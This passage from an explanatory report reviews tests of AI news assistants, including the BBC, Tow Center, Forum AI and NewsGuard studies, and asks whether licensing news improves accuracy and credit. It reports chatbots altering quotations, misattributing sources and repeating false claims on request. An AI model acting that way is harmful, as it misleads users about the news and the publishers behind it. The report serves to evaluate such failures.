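Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the October study in July 2026. Several newer tests are smaller or narrower. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes one by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

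Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines questions of fact with judgments on which reasonable graders may disagree, so the 36% is easier to interpret. Neither figure is directly comparable with the EBU's, because the questions and grading differed.

Assistants do better when they are tested on whether they accept a known falsehood. The radio network NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse. Siri AI resembles both chatbots and these summaries, since it holds a conversation but is also the quick way to look something up on a phone.

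An answer can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reviews audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgment, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

### What a licence can and cannot fix

Licensed articles can clearly help prevent one kind of error, outdated answers. In the EBU study, some assistants still named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death in April 2025. An assistant that looks up the AP's latest reports before it answers should not make that mistake.

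The model can still give a wrong answer after the search finds a relevant article. Suppose a newspaper reports at 10 p.m. that a by-election candidate leads by 300 votes with two polling stations still to count, then reports an hour later that the candidate has lost. The search might find only the first story, or it might find both and the model might combine the early lead with the final result. Even with a single correct article, the model writes its own sentences, so "leads by 300 votes" can become "won by 300 votes".

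For its first study, the BBC lifted its usual blocks so that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity could read its website, then asked them 100 questions about the news. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. Today's models are considerably better, but the study shows that access to an article does not guarantee an accurate account of it.

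An answer can get the facts right and still credit the wrong publisher. In some systems, the model marks its sources as it writes, while others match the finished sentences to pages in a second step. Either method can pick a page that covers the same event but was not the source. Republished copies make correct credit harder, because software that looks for a matching page may rate a copy of an AP report as highly as the AP's own version. Apple has not said how Siri AI chooses its links.

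The most direct evidence on licensing and credit comes from a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published by the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts of ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked each tool to identify the article, its publisher, its date and its web address. According to 9to5Mac, the tools were right less than 40% of the time on average, with Perplexity the best at 63% and Grok-3 the worst at 6%.

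Licensing agreements did not guarantee correct credit. Hearst's agreement with OpenAI was already in force, but ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from Hearst's San Francisco Chronicle and did not link to it. Several tools also linked to republished copies of articles, the same problem Scire had when a link led to Yahoo News.

The Tow Center's task was unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. A tool that fails at it might still link correctly to an article it has just used to write an answer. The test is also old by AI standards. It is good evidence that a contract alone does not produce correct links, but weak evidence of how often Siri AI gets them wrong.

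There is some evidence that good sources improve accuracy. In February 2026, three NewsGuard researchers tested whether voice assistants would repeat false claims when asked to (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *Risky AI*). ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Google's Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. The researchers attribute Alexa+'s refusals to its access to accurate news. Amazon licenses reporting for Alexa+ from several publishers, including the AP.

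Their explanation is plausible, but others are hard to rule out. Amazon may have made Alexa+ quicker to refuse suspicious requests, which would produce the same score without any news articles. OpenAI and Google also license news, so licensing alone cannot explain the difference. An assistant that refuses to repeat a hoax may still misreport a real event.

A licence may have more effect on whether a publisher appears at all. *Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC in their news answers, although it is Britain's most popular news outlet. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers. IPPR partly blames unclear rules on how AI companies may use journalism. Apple's agreement with the BBC removes that obstacle for Siri AI, but it will bring the BBC little recognition if the links lead to other sites.
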